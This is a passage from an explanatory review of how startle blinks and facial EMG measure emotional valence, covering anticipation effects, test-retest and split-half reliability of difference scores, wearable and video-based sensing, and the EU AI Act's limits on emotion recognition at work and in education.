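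The effect of anticipation on the blink can also change with repetition. In *Effects of anticipated emotional category and temporal predictability on the startle reflex*, Parisi, Hajcak and colleagues (2017) analyzed recordings from 82 students who always knew what kind of picture was coming. Sometimes it appeared at the end of a countdown, and sometimes it could appear at any moment. Over the whole task, blinks were largest before unpleasant pictures, smaller before pleasant ones and smallest before neutral ones. They were also somewhat larger when the timing was unpredictable. By the end, most of these differences had faded, and when students knew the timing, their blinks were smaller before pleasant pictures than before neutral ones, the reverse of the pattern at the start.

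The pleasant pictures showed food and affectionate scenes, which are milder than erotica, so the students may have stopped caring about them. The same expectation enlarged the blink early in a session and reduced it later.

A warning can also change the blink once the awaited event arrives. Sege, Bradley and Lang (2014), in *Startle modulation during emotional anticipation and perception*, did not find the usual larger blinks during unpleasant pictures when people knew what was coming. The students in Pastor's study showed only a small increase that was not statistically significant. A person may therefore dislike an event but blink normally during it because they expected it.

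The postauricular reflex, a twitch behind the ear, grows when people see pleasant pictures. In *Opposing roles for amygdala and vmPFC*, it also grew when people saw a signal for food, before there was anything to enjoy. The reflex is a promising sign of a positive reaction, but it doesn't separate liking from wanting or anticipation.

### What a reading can support

Suppose a researcher records someone playing a game with occasional prizes. A relaxed brow just before a possible prize is some evidence that the player wants it or enjoys the prospect, but little evidence of how much she will like it. A large startle blink at that moment suggests that she expects something important, though she could be hoping for a win or fearing a loss.

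A relaxed brow is better evidence that a player likes a prize when it is recorded just after she receives the prize than while she is waiting for it. A smaller startle blink just after she receives it would support the same conclusion, provided she isn't concentrating hard or preparing to move. The evidence is stronger if the game is over, because she is then less likely to be thinking about the next prize.

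If the researcher doesn't know when the prizes came, a relaxed brow could mean wanting, liking or both, and a large blink could even accompany pleasant excitement. A strong reaction may also be more likely to come from wanting than from liking. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires, partly because the brain circuits for liking are smaller and easier to disrupt.

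Averaging over a long period makes this worse, because people can want something for much longer than they enjoy it. Suppose the player spends 50 minutes of an hour wanting prizes and five minutes enjoying them, and that both feelings are one standard deviation stronger than usual. With Korb's figures for food, the wanting would lower her average corrugator activity by about 2.3 points (2.8 × 50 ÷ 60), and the enjoyment by about 1.9 points (23.2 × 5 ÷ 60). Korb's recordings covered only a few seconds at a time, so the effects might not last for minutes. But if they did, a game designer rewarded for relaxing players' brows could do it by keeping players waiting for prizes.

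## How reliable are the scores for a single person?

The experiments so far mostly compare group averages. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug has made one patient less fearful needs a score that stays about the same when she repeats the measurement under the same conditions. Researchers check this in two ways.

Internal consistency is how well scores from one half of a session's trials agree with scores from the other half. The researcher usually works out one score per person from the odd-numbered trials and another from the even-numbered ones, then correlates the two across people. Because half a session gives a noisier score than a whole one, she adjusts the result upward with the Spearman-Brown formula:

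*internal consistency = 2 × correlation between halves ÷ (1 + correlation between halves)*

A correlation of 0.50 between the halves becomes 0.67. Temporal stability is the correlation between people's scores in one session and their scores in a later one. For both split-half reliability and temporal stability, 1 means perfect agreement about how people compare with one another, and 0 means none.

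### Large average effects, poor individual scores

Suppose that unpleasant pictures enlarge everyone's blink by exactly 7 µV. Random variation still scatters the recorded scores, so one person gets 15 µV and another gets −2. Averaging 100 people brings back a figure close to 7, and the effect looks very secure. But the person who scored 15 is no more likely than anyone else to score high next week, so temporal stability is about zero. In general:

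*reliability = variance of the true differences between people ÷ total variance of the scores*

Reliability can be low because people hardly differ or because the scores are noisy. In either case, a researcher cannot tell who reacts most strongly. If the scores are noisy, she also cannot say much about any one person.

### Three tasks on two visits

Kaye and colleagues tested 128 people, half of them women, on two visits a week apart. Everyone did three tasks at each visit. Most earlier studies of this kind had 20 to 60 participants.

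In the resting task, participants looked at a cross on a blank screen for two and a half minutes while nine startle probes sounded. The score was the average blink.

In the threat-of-shock task, colored squares appeared for five seconds at a time. In some periods a shock came at the end of every square, in others it could come at any moment, and in the safe periods it never came. The researchers set the shock to the strongest level each person would tolerate. They disconnected the wire before every safe period so that participants would believe they were safe. The score was the average blink during squares in the threat periods minus the average during squares in the safe periods.

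Participants did the picture-viewing task described earlier, with twelve pictures in each category and startle probes on eight of them. At the second visit they saw a different set of pictures, matched to the first for content and average ratings.

The table gives the results for scores in microvolts, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The sizes are averages over both visits.

| Score | Average size or change (µV) | Internal consistency | Temporal stability |
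|---|---|---|---|
| Startle at rest | 79.9 | 0.95 [0.93, 0.97] | 0.89 [0.85, 0.92] |
| Startle, predictable shock | +36.5 | 0.81 [0.72, 0.87] | 0.71 [0.60, 0.79] |
| Startle, unpredictable shock | +24.7 | 0.64 [0.48, 0.76] | 0.71 [0.60, 0.79] |
| Startle, unpleasant pictures | +7.2 | 0.14 [−0.20, 0.41] | 0.50 [0.35, 0.63] |
| Startle, pleasant pictures | −2.9 | −0.10 [−0.38, 0.23] | −0.01 [−0.19, 0.18] |
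| Corrugator, unpleasant pictures | +0.78 | 0.54 [0.33, 0.68] | 0.56 [0.42, 0.67] |
| Corrugator, pleasant pictures | +0.02 | 0.21 [−0.12, 0.45] | 0.20 [0.02, 0.36] |

Kaye and colleagues call reliability values below 0.5 poor, values from 0.5 up to 0.8 adequate, and higher ones good. The blink at rest is the most reliable score, but it measures only the size of a person's reflex, not whether they feel good or bad. Among the scores that compare an emotional condition with a neutral one, the blink under threat of shock is the most reliable. That score is about fear, and the study has nothing comparable for pleasure. Pleasant pictures reduced the blink slightly on average, but the size of a person's reduction at the first visit did not predict its size at the second. Pleasant pictures did not lower corrugator activity even on average.

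The best muscle to record also depends on the task. Threat of shock raised corrugator activity by only about 0.17 µV, far less than unpleasant pictures did. The internal consistency of this response was 0.45 for predictable shocks and below zero for unpredictable ones. Kaye and colleagues suggest that people frown more at pictures because some have social content.

These figures also give a rough margin of error for one person. At the first visit, the confidence interval for the blink's average increase during unpleasant pictures ran from 4.4 to 8.2 µV. With 114 people in the analysis, individual scores must have had a standard deviation of about 10 µV. The 95 percent margin of error on one person's score is therefore about 19 µV in either direction if reliability is 0.14, or 14 µV if it is 0.50. The average increase at that visit was only 6.3 µV, so someone with a typical reaction could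 easily score below zero, as if the pictures had calmed him. For predictable shocks, the same calculation gives a margin of about 29 µV around an average increase of 36 µV.

### What subtraction does to reliability

The blink itself is very reliable, but modulation scores are not, because each score is the difference between two averages that are nearly the same for any one person. People with large blinks during neutral pictures also have large blinks during unpleasant ones. Subtraction removes this shared part, which was the reliable part, and keeps the errors from both averages.

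Suppose that each condition's average has a variance *V* across people and a reliability *R*, and that the two averages correlate *c* with each other:

*error variance of the difference = 2V × (1 − R)*

*total variance of the difference = 2V × (1 − c)*

Reliability is the share of the total that isn't error, so:

*reliability of the difference = 1 − (1 − R) ÷ (1 − c) = (R − c) ÷ (1 − c)*

If the two conditions have different reliabilities, *R* is their mean. The formula assumes that the conditions have equal variances and that their errors are unrelated.

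Suppose the standard deviation is 50 µV in each condition, so *V* is 2,500, and the two averages each have a reliability of 0.95 and correlate at 0.94. Each average then has an error variance of 125, so the difference between them has an error variance of 250. The total variance of the difference is 2 × 2,500 × 0.06, or 300. The remaining 50 reflects true differences between people, so the reliability of the difference is only about 0.17, even though both averages are highly reliable.

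The reliability of the difference also depends heavily on the correlation between conditions. If some people reacted much more strongly to a threat than others, the correlation might fall to 0.75, and the reliability would rise to 0.80. This is probably part of why threat of shock gives more reliable scores than pictures do. It probably also helps that the shock is the same every time, while one unpleasant picture may show a snake and another a burned face.

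A paper can report excellent internal consistency without showing that its modulation scores are reliable. *Event-related potentials to acoustic startle probes*, by Nelson, Hajcak and Shankman, reports a study of 119 students under threat of shock in which the blink's internal consistency exceeded 0.9 and hardly changed after the fourth trial. But the paper calculated this separately for each condition, so the figure applies to the scores being subtracted, not to the difference between them.

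The same thing happens outside psychophysiology. *Test-retest reliability of a smartphone-based approach-avoidance task* compares how quickly people approach and avoid emotional faces. Average reaction times had a retest reliability of 0.75, but the tendency to approach or avoid, which comes from subtracting reaction times, had a reliability of 0.20 to 0.25, depending on how it was calculated.

### How can stability exceed consistency?

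Blink scores during unpleasant pictures agreed better across a week (0.50) than across two halves of the same session (0.14). This looks impossible, because a noisy score should not agree better with a later score than with one from the same session.

Chance may explain much of it. With eight probes in each category, each half-session score compares just four blinks during unpleasant pictures with four during neutral ones. Both confidence intervals are wide enough to include a true value of 0.4.

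Kaye and colleagues suggest that a few pictures may distinguish people well and consistently, while the rest add mostly noise. This could make the score for a whole session fairly stable even though responses to different pictures were barely correlated. But participants saw different pictures on the two visits, so no single picture can explain the stability. Similar pictures might explain it, because both sets had a similar mix of content.

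That mix may also have made two whole sessions more alike than two halves of one session. Each participant saw the pictures in a different random order, so one person's odd-numbered trials might have included most of the mutilations and the even-numbered ones most of the milder scenes. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that the two halves are interchangeable, which is doubtful with so few pictures.

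### Old pictures and new ones

Kaye's group changed the pictures between visits because of an earlier study from the same university. In *Temporal stability of the emotion-modulated startle response*, Larson, Ruffalo and colleagues (2000) tested students twice, four weeks apart, with 63 pictures each time. Of the 49 students in the final analysis, 23 saw the same pictures at the second session and 26 saw new ones. The table gives the correlations between sessions.

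| Blink score | Same pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant minus neutral | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Pleasant minus neutral | −0.09 | 0.44 |
| Pleasant and unpleasant together minus neutral | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Unpleasant minus pleasant | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Blink size itself correlated 0.89 between sessions, the same as in Kaye's resting task. On average, the old pictures still changed the blink in the usual way, although Larson and colleagues had expected familiar pictures to lose their emotional effect. However, the way people compared with one another changed, and the researchers also suggested that some people find it easier to control their reactions to a picture they have seen before.

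The last two rows matter most for measuring valence. New pictures gave a clearly higher correlation than old ones only in the third row, which contrasts exciting pictures with dull ones. The last row compares unpleasant pictures with pleasant ones that were about equally arousing, and neither correlation was statistically significant. The students may therefore have reacted consistently to arousal but not to valence, although with 26 people, a correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.58. *Independence of valence modulation and prepulse inhibition* (Hawk and Cook, 2000) similarly reported a split-half reliability of only 0.10 for unpleasant minus pleasant within a single session.

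Kaye's results for unpleasant pictures are close to Larson's (0.50 and 0.55), but their results for pleasant pictures conflict. Kaye and colleagues used new pictures, as Larson and colleagues recommended, and found no stability. Larson's students heard 18 probes per category instead of eight, but more than doubling the trials can't make a score reliable when it has almost no consistent signal. Kaye's sample was more than four times as large as Larson's group with new pictures, so the result near zero deserves more weight.

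Manber, Allen and colleagues found in *Valence-dependent modulation of psychophysiological measures* (2000) that even the average pattern can change. They tested 27 young women twice, two weeks apart. At the first session, the blink followed valence as expected. At the second, it was larger for slides the women found more arousing, and its relationship with valence was curved. The pleasant slides seemed to be responsible, since erotic ones still reduced the blink but action scenes did not. Kaye's group chose extra erotic pictures for this reason, but the effect of pleasant pictures still shrank from −4.2 µV at the first visit to −1.6 µV at the second, when it was no longer statistically significant.

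If affect-modulated startle reflects a lasting trait that is partly genetic, it should be more similar in identical twins than in fraternal twins. Larson and colleagues cite preliminary findings from 1997 that it was. Kaye and colleagues cite a more rigorous 2014 study that found no sign that startle modulation during pictures is heritable, although the overall size of the blink was highly heritable.

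Poor reliability also hides real relationships with other measures. Larson and colleagues found no link between their blink scores and questionnaires about mood and personality. Errors in either measure shrink a correlation:

*observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)*

If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and a blink score has a reliability of 0.14, a true correlation of 0.50 between what they measure will appear as about 0.17. A study of 49 people would usually fail to detect a correlation that small.

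### The facial muscles over weeks and months

Most studies find the corrugator more dependable than the blink. In Manber's study, both the corrugator and the zygomaticus showed the expected pattern in both sessions, though the zygomaticus responded less the second time. Lee, Shackman and colleagues (2009), in *Test-retest reliability of voluntary emotion regulation*, measured the blink and the corrugator twice, four weeks apart. The two measures were about equally sensitive to unpleasant pictures on average, but only the corrugator distinguished reliably between people. They concluded that the corrugator behaves like a measure of a trait, and that the blink should be interpreted with caution.

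Across the Manber and Lee studies, the corrugator's stability for unpleasant pictures ranged from 0.61 to 0.84. Kaye's figure of 0.56 is lower, and only slightly higher than the 0.50 for the blink. The corrugator's advantage is clearer in internal consistency, where Kaye's figures were 0.54 for the corrugator and 0.14 for the blink.

Later work is less encouraging about single muscles. In *Reliability of surface facial electromyography*, Hess, Arslan and colleagues (2017) examined data from one study of facial mimicry and one of reactions to pictures. When they scored each muscle as a difference between conditions, only the corrugator had acceptable internal consistency, and retest reliability was low. Scores that describe a pattern across muscles, such as high zygomaticus activity together with low corrugator activity, had good stability over 24 months in the first study and 15 months in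 the second.

A person's score can be stable for reasons other than what they feel. In the mimicry study, the effect of the presentation method was more reliable than the effect of the emotion. Hess and colleagues conclude that many things besides emotional content affect people's faces, and that these influences persist over time. Someone who always smiles a little at photographs and never at videos would have a consistent score that is a poor measure of their enjoyment.

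Even deliberate expressions vary from day to day. *High-resolution surface electromyographic activities of facial muscles* describes recordings of healthy adults making six basic emotional expressions. With one standard arrangement of electrodes, reliability ranged from 0.80 for fear to 0.95 for happiness within a session, but only from 0.58 to 0.69 between days. These figures come from many muscles and a different statistic, so they don't set a strict upper limit for the corrugator. But if people can't repeat deliberate expressions more consistently than this, a stability of 0.56 for small involuntary frowns is about the best one could hope for.

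The resting level that researchers subtract is probably not the main source of error. In *Temporal dynamics of positive emotion regulation*, each person's activity was very consistent across the eight-second rests before pictures, with an average consistency of 0.97 for the corrugator and 0.87 for the zygomaticus.

### Raw or standardized scores?

Rescaling each blink by the person's own average and spread lowered most of the reliability figures in Kaye's study. For predictable shocks, internal consistency fell from 0.81 to 0.57 and stability from 0.71 to 0.58. For unpleasant pictures, stability fell from 0.50 to 0.40.

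Raw scores may be more reliable partly because they depend on the size of a person's reflex. If two people's blinks grow by the same percentage under threat, the one with the larger reflex gets the higher raw score. She will probably score higher again next week, because blink size is very stable, but nothing suggests that she is more afraid. Larson and colleagues note that blink size may depend heavily on factors such as muscle size and fat. This is less of a problem for a doctor comparing one patient's scores before and after treatment, since the patient's anatomy stays the same, but it could mislead a researcher looking for the most fearful person in a group.

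Standardizing also has drawbacks. The researcher divides by a standard deviation estimated from a few dozen blinks, and that standard deviation depends partly on how strongly the task affects the person. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Psychophysiology Methods* page warns that reasonable choices about how to score blinks can have "large and unintended consequences" for a study's conclusions.

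### Blinks that fade or never appear

Some people hardly blink at the noise. Kaye and colleagues left out seven participants whose average blink at rest was under 5 µV at either visit. In Larson's first session, 14 of the 71 students either didn't respond to the probes or had unusable recordings on more than half of the trials. Studies of groups can exclude such people, but the averages then describe only those with a working reflex. A doctor can't use the method on a patient whose reflex is missing, and she can't take the missing reflex as a sign of calmness.

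In everyone else, the blink habituates, or weakens with repetition. The average blink at rest in Kaye's study fell from 87 to 73 µV in a week. Subtraction would remove most of a uniform decline, but the decline can differ between conditions. Nelson and colleagues gave their students a six-second countdown that ended in a shock during some periods, told them during others that a shock could come at any time, and promised safety during the rest. At first, both kinds of threat enlarged the blink during the countdown. By the end of the task, only the unpredictable threat still did.

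A patient tested late in such a session might seem to have lost his fear of the predictable shock when he had only become used to it. Kaye's group found no such loss between visits. They used stronger shocks than Nelson's students, who chose a level that was "highly annoying but not painful." Kaye's probes also sounded only just before the shock was due, when fear was probably highest. Researchers still use the countdown version, as in *Transdiagnostic physiological correlates of unpredictable threat anticipation*, a 2026 study from the University of Hamburg.

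### How many trials would be enough?

More trials reduce noise, and another form of the Spearman-Brown formula estimates how many a researcher needs:

*times as many trials = wanted × (1 − observed) ÷ (observed × (1 − wanted))*

Here "observed" is the internal consistency of the existing task and "wanted" is the target. Kaye and colleagues estimate that the picture task would need five to 13 times as many startle probes to reach even marginal consistency. They give their target as 0.60, but their estimate matches a target of 0.50. The formula gives about eight to 20 times as many probes for a target of 0.60.

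The table shows the formula's results for a target reliability of 0.80, which Kaye and colleagues call good. The trials are probes for the blink and pictures for the corrugator.

| Score | Trials per condition in the study | Internal consistency | Trials per condition for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startle, predictable shock | 8 | 0.81 | 8 |
| Startle, unpredictable shock | 8 | 0.64 | 18 |
| Corrugator, unpleasant pictures | 12 | 0.54 | 41 |
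| Corrugator, pleasant pictures | 12 | 0.21 | 181 |
| Startle, unpleasant pictures | 8 | 0.14 | 197 |

The table omits the blink during pleasant pictures because the formula can't be applied to a negative figure. The last row is very uncertain. If the true reliability is 0.50, as the correlation between visits suggests, 32 probes per category would be enough, but if it is 0.14, the session would last about seven hours at the pace of Kaye's task.

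A doctor may only want to show, for example, that unpleasant pictures enlarge one patient's blink at all. Given the margins of error worked out above, a patient with an average reaction would need roughly 40 to 70 probes in each category before his score reliably differed from zero.

Strong reactions take fewer trials to measure reliably. People frown when they make a mistake in a speeded task, and *Stability and reliability of error‐related electromyography over the corrugator supercilii* found that 14 mistakes were enough for a stable and reliable corrugator response. The response to correct answers took between 56 and 82 trials. These counts apply to each response separately, and measuring the difference between the two may take more trials.

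All these estimates assume that the hundredth trial is as informative as the first, which is unlikely because people habituate. Spreading the trials over several days with new pictures would help. Averaging repeated measurements raised the reliability of the smartphone task's scores from 0.25 to 0.73, which takes about eight measurements according to the Spearman-Brown formula. But an average over eight days describes how a person usually reacts, so a doctor couldn't use it to find out how the patient felt on a particular day.

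## Can the measures be used outside the laboratory?

Measuring people over many days would make their scores more reliable, and this would be much easier if they could wear the equipment at home or at work. But laboratory participants sit still and silent, looking at pictures the researcher chose, whereas in daily life people talk, eat and walk around, and often nobody knows what they are reacting to. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring*, a review from January 2026, describes facial EMG as still largely confined to laboratories because movement, misplaced electrodes and electrical noise easily spoil the signal.

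### Talking, eating and drifting signals

The zygomaticus, the smile muscle, also moves the mouth during speech and eating. *Exploring motor speech patterns in adults with minimally verbal autism spectrum disorder* used electrodes on this muscle to study speech, and *Controlled and Real-Life Investigation of Optical Tracking Sensors in Smart Glasses* used cheek movements to detect eating. A person's average zygomaticus activity over a day may therefore depend mostly on how much she talked and chewed. Software could discard those periods, but the remaining record might then leave out some of the best parts of the day, because people enjoy many of their meals and conversations.

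Another problem is finding a baseline to subtract, because in daily life no picture appears to mark when a reaction begins. Suppose someone has been sad and frowning slightly since breakfast. Subtracting her recent average removes the sadness too, but without that subtraction, a sensor that slips or dries out can look like a change of mood. The choice matters even in the laboratory. *Optimal processing of surface facial EMG to identify emotional expressions* compared ways of processing recordings from 100 adults and found that baseline correction and standardization made the most difference.

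Wearing electrodes can also change how people feel. In *Reduction of appearance artifacts in wearable on-skin electronics*, Liu, Ito and colleagues (2026) had volunteers talk with a partner for five minutes while wearing ordinary gel electrodes on the face, nearly invisible ones, or none. Volunteers rated their feelings as more pleasant after the conversation than before it if they wore no electrodes or the nearly invisible ones, but less pleasant if they wore gel electrodes. The partners of those wearing gel electrodes also felt less comfortable. A recording made with visible electrodes around other people may therefore partly measure the embarrassment of wearing them.

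The invisible electrodes are films about 200 nanometers thick, with a mesh of silver wires. They worked for 12 hours of ordinary life, including research work, dinner and a movie, but they recorded eye movements rather than smiles or frowns. When the researchers demonstrated facial EMG, they only distinguished chewing from clenching the jaw. The thin copper wires that carry the signal are fragile and slightly visible.

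### Sensors inside a virtual reality headset

A headset can hold electrodes against the face without glue or gel. *Facial EMG sensing for monitoring affect using a wearable device* reports a study in which 38 people watched 25 short videos in a virtual cinema while wearing a headset with dry electrodes built into its soft frame. Some of the researchers worked for Emteq, which makes the sensors. The researchers analysed activity in the corrugator (the frown muscle), the zygomaticus (the smile muscle) on both sides, and the muscle around each eye, which also tightens in a broad smile.

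After each video, participants had ten seconds to rate their feelings on nine-point scales. Valence ratings averaged 3.2 for the unpleasant videos, 4.7 for the neutral ones and 6.6 for the pleasant ones. The table shows how muscle activity correlated with these ratings in each half of the scale.

| Muscle | Unpleasant to neutral (ratings 1 to 5) | Neutral to pleasant (ratings 5 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
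| Around the left eye | −0.24 | 0.64 |
| Around the right eye | −0.27 | 0.61 |
| Left zygomaticus | −0.06 (not significant) | 0.41 |
| Right zygomaticus | −0.11 (not significant) | 0.45 |
| Corrugator | −0.13 (not significant) | −0.02 (not significant) |

The headset was best at measuring how pleasant the pleasant videos were, particularly through the muscles around the eyes. But activity in the eye and cheek muscles also rose with arousal, and the pleasant videos were much more arousing than the neutral ones, so some of the response may reflect arousal. Corrugator activity didn't change reliably with arousal, so it is a purer sign of valence, but a weak one. Across the whole scale it correlated −0.20 with valence, so the ratings accounted for only about 4 percent of its variation. Corrugator activity differed between pleasant and unpleasant videos, but neither kind differed reliably from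 neutral.

The order of the videos also makes the results harder to interpret. Everyone saw five neutral videos, then six unpleasant ones, five more neutral ones and finally nine pleasant ones. If a muscle relaxed or a sensor's contact changed slowly over the session, the readings during the pleasant videos would differ from the earlier ones whatever people felt. The neutral and unpleasant videos had the same average position in the sequence, so a steady drift in the readings can't explain why the eye and cheek muscles were more active during unpleasant videos than neutral ones. But it could explain some of the drop in corrugator activity during the pleasant videos.

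The scoring method would also need to change for daily use. The researchers scaled each person's readings between their lowest and highest readings of the whole session, so a score depended partly on what else the person had watched. A headset giving readings from moment to moment couldn't be scored this way, because those limits aren't known until the session ends.

### When people move

Movement weakened the relationship between facial EMG and valence in an earlier test. In *Emotional valence sensing using a wearable facial EMG device*, Sato, Murata and colleagues (2021) first used both a conventional wired device and a wearable one to record 15 people as they watched films. Participants then watched the films again and moved a slider to show how they had felt at each moment. The regression coefficient linking valence to corrugator activity was −0.21 with the wired device and −0.17 with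 the wearable one. For the zygomaticus, it was 0.15 with both. So the wearable device did almost as well as the wired one while people sat still.

In a second experiment, participants played a bowling game on a Wii console, swinging a controller as if it were a ball. The coefficients fell to −0.03 for the corrugator and 0.03 for the zygomaticus. Both were statistically significant on a one-sided test, but only marginally so after the researchers removed outlying readings. Sato and colleagues point out that the game produced milder feelings than the films, so movement may not be the only reason for the drop. Both experiments took place in a laboratory, and the researchers write that the device remains unproven in natural settings.

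Harder exercise can move the facial muscles directly. Ibrahim, Ketko and colleagues (2024), in *Facial electromyography during exercise using soft electrode array*, attached a soft sheet of 16 dry electrodes to the faces of six people who cycled to exhaustion. The electrodes stayed on despite heavy sweating, and the cyclists found them comfortable. But background activity with a neutral face rose from 16 µV at rest to 36 µV at the hardest stage. In Kaye's picture-viewing task, unpleasant pictures raised corrugator activity by less than 1 µV. The comparison is rough because the cyclists' electrodes pick up more background than the usual pair over one muscle, but the response to unpleasant pictures is clearly small relative to the noise.

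When the cyclists smiled on request at the end of each stage, activity over the corrugator rose and fell with activity in a thigh muscle (r = 0.82). Someone enjoying a steep climb might therefore appear to be frowning. The cyclists also had to stay silent throughout, which few people would do on an ordinary ride.

### Glasses and ear-worn devices

Glasses are easier to wear than electrodes, but EMG needs firm, constant contact with the skin. *Towards smart glasses for facial expression recognition using OMG and machine learning*, by the developers of the OCOsense glasses, calls this impractical in a glasses frame. Their glasses instead use optomyography, which tracks tiny movements of the skin with optical sensors 4 to 30 millimeters away from it. This method would miss a muscle that tenses without moving the skin.

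Most of the evidence on the glasses' accuracy comes from posed expressions. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Label-Efficient Facial Expression Recognition using Smart Glasses* (Gao, Kiprijanovska and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 75 people who followed video instructions to smile, frown, raise their eyebrows or squeeze their eyes shut. The best system told these expressions and a neutral face apart with 91 percent accuracy, including in people it hadn't been trained on.

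Ordinary activities make expressions harder to recognize. Gao and colleagues describe two earlier tests that used an F1 score, which is 1 when a system finds every example and raises no false alarms. The score was 0.90 in a test of 27 people that included only posed expressions and neutral faces, and 0.78 in a test of 55 people that added a category for eating, speaking and grinding the teeth. Even a perfect score would only mean that the glasses could recognize smiles, including a shop assistant's polite smile, which may not reflect pleasant feeling.

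*Optomyography-based sensing of facial expression derived arousal and valence*, a 2023 study of adults with depression, also offers some evidence about feelings rather than expressions. Signals from the cheek and brow followed participants' ratings of videos. The researchers present everyday use as a future application.

Developers of newer EMG equipment have often started with deliberate movements too. Funk, Levit and colleagues (2024) tested a mask this way in *Wireless high-resolution surface facial electromyography mask for discrimination of standardized facial expressions*. For *emg2face* (2026), 25 people smiled, frowned and counted to five with 64 electrodes on their faces and seatbelts holding their torsos in a chair. *Beyond Hearing* (2025) checked the muscle signal from ear-worn electrodes by asking people to blink and bite. These tests show that the sensors detect muscle activity,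 but small, involuntary reactions are much harder to detect than a deliberate smile.

Another option is a camera in the frame. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 160 papers, including one on EmoGlass, which films part of the wearer's face. Fifteen people wore it for three days of ordinary life, and its readings matched their own reports 73 percent of the time. How good that is depends on how often they reported each feeling. If they had reported feeling neutral 70 percent of the time, a device that always registered "neutral" would have been almost as accurate.

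The table separates tests of portable equipment in the laboratory from tests in daily life.

| Device | Signal | Setting | What researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality headset | Facial EMG | Laboratory | Ratings of videos |
| Wearable EMG device | Facial EMG | Laboratory, including a bowling game | Ratings of films and of the game |
| Soft electrode sheet | Facial EMG | Laboratory, while cycling | Exertion |
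| Invisible electrodes | Eye movements | 12 hours of daily life | Not compared with feelings |
| OCOsense glasses | Skin movement | Laboratory | Posed expressions; ratings of videos |
| OCOsense glasses | Skin movement | Daily life | Eating |
| EmoGlass | Camera images | Three days of daily life | Reported emotions |

Of these tests, only the EmoGlass test compared readings with people's feelings in daily life, and it didn't use EMG. A signal can remain usable through a day of walking and talking without indicating valence, or it may follow valence in a quiet room but become unusable during normal activity.

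### Reading faces from video

Software that analyzes expressions in ordinary video needs no equipment on the face. Programs such as FaceReader detect visible movements, such as a lowered brow or a raised lip corner, and infer emotions from combinations of them. They do well with clear, posed expressions; an earlier version of FaceReader correctly identified 88 percent of the emotions in two standard collections of such expressions. But when people simply look at emotional pictures, facial EMG has usually been more sensitive and quicker to respond.

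Many of those comparisons may have underestimated the software's accuracy, because the electrodes covered parts of the face that it analyzes. Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova (2026), in *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing’s detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, tested this with 88 people in a laboratory. Participants looked at 32 photographs of dogs, some visibly ill, and decided how much of their payment to donate for each one. FaceReader analyzed video of everyone's face. The researchers also used electrodes to record corrugator and zygomaticus activity in one group of 43 people, while the other 45 wore no electrodes. Everyone later viewed the photographs again and rated how they felt.

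The table gives the correlations across the 32 photographs, using each group's average response to each one.

| Comparison | Group with electrodes | Group without electrodes |
|---|---|---|
| Corrugator EMG and self-rated valence | −0.87 | – |
| FaceReader valence and self-rated valence | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Corrugator EMG and donations | 0.86 | – |
| FaceReader valence and donations | −0.51 | −0.83 |
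| Self-rated valence and donations | −0.77 | −0.96 |

In the group with electrodes, corrugator EMG matched people's ratings much more closely than FaceReader did. In the group without electrodes, FaceReader matched the ratings as closely as EMG had in the first group. Zygomaticus activity was not significantly related to either the ratings or the donations.

The electrodes are a likely reason for FaceReader's poor result, but the groups differed in other ways. Four people in the electrode group wore glasses and two had short beards, while nobody in the other group had either. FaceReader also analyzed five frames a second in the electrode group and ten in the other. Recording the same people with and without electrodes would have removed most of these differences, but Shepelenko and colleagues avoided this because reactions weaken when people see the same photographs twice.

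These correlations are based on averages across people, so they don't show that either method can track one person's feelings. By the formula given earlier, a correlation of −0.87 in data averaged across 40 people (the number with usable EMG) could come from a correlation of only about −0.27 in a typical person, close to the −0.20 from the virtual reality headset.

Video would have its own difficulties in daily life. A laptop camera can record a face only while someone is at the laptop, and poor light, a turned head or a hand on the chin can hide the expression. Video also has the baseline problem. When the researchers didn't subtract FaceReader's reading from the second before each photograph, its correlation with self-rated valence in the group without electrodes fell from 0.87 to 0.71.

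### Startle probes at home

The startle blink is even less suited to continuous monitoring than facial EMG, because each reading requires a separate loud noise. A patient with an average reaction would need the 40 to 70 probes per condition estimated earlier. At one probe every 45 seconds, he would have to stay in an unpleasant state for 30 to 50 minutes, then in a neutral state for just as long. His blinks would weaken over that time. The noise would probably spoil any pleasant state he was in, and it could be dangerous if he were driving.

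The experimenter would lose control of the sound as well. Laboratories set the noise to a fixed level, but the loudness of a noise played through a phone depends on the phone's volume setting, the headphones and how well they fit. Traffic or music can partly mask the noise. If the noise is louder at home than in the office, larger blinks at home don't mean the person is unhappier there. A doorbell ringing just before the noise could also change the blink.

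A short test at home is more realistic. The person could sit in a quiet room while a phone or headset showed pictures, played the noises and measured the blinks. Comparing blinks within one sitting would remove much of the uncertainty about loudness. But to measure valence, the test would have to find larger blinks during unpleasant pictures than during pleasant ones. A device that accurately measures blink size or prepulse inhibition (the effect of a faint stimulus just before the noise) may not detect this difference. The difference is also small, and it is unreliable for one person even in the laboratory.

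### Legal limits in the European Union

Some uses may be illegal even if the technology works. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits the use of AI systems to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025. In guidelines issued that month, the European Commission interpreted the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics.

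The definition doesn't name facial EMG, but muscle activity is a physiological characteristic. An AI headset that used facial EMG to tell an employer which workers were unhappy would therefore seem to fall under the ban, just as a camera used for that purpose would. Under the Act's introductory text, detecting a frown or a smile counts as emotion recognition only if the system uses it to infer an emotion. The text also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that used the same electrodes only to detect a tired driver wouldn't count. Outside work and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk.

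## Can people change the readings on purpose or with drugs?

Walla (2026), in *Utilizing the Walla Emotion Model to Standardize Terminological Clarity*, calls affect-modulated startle a "gold standard" because the blink reflex is extremely difficult to suppress and, in his view, immune to "cognitive pollution." This is the distortion that arises when people think about how they feel, or ought to feel, and put it into words. The blink should therefore reveal people's true reaction even when they fake a smile, a gesture or a tone of voice.

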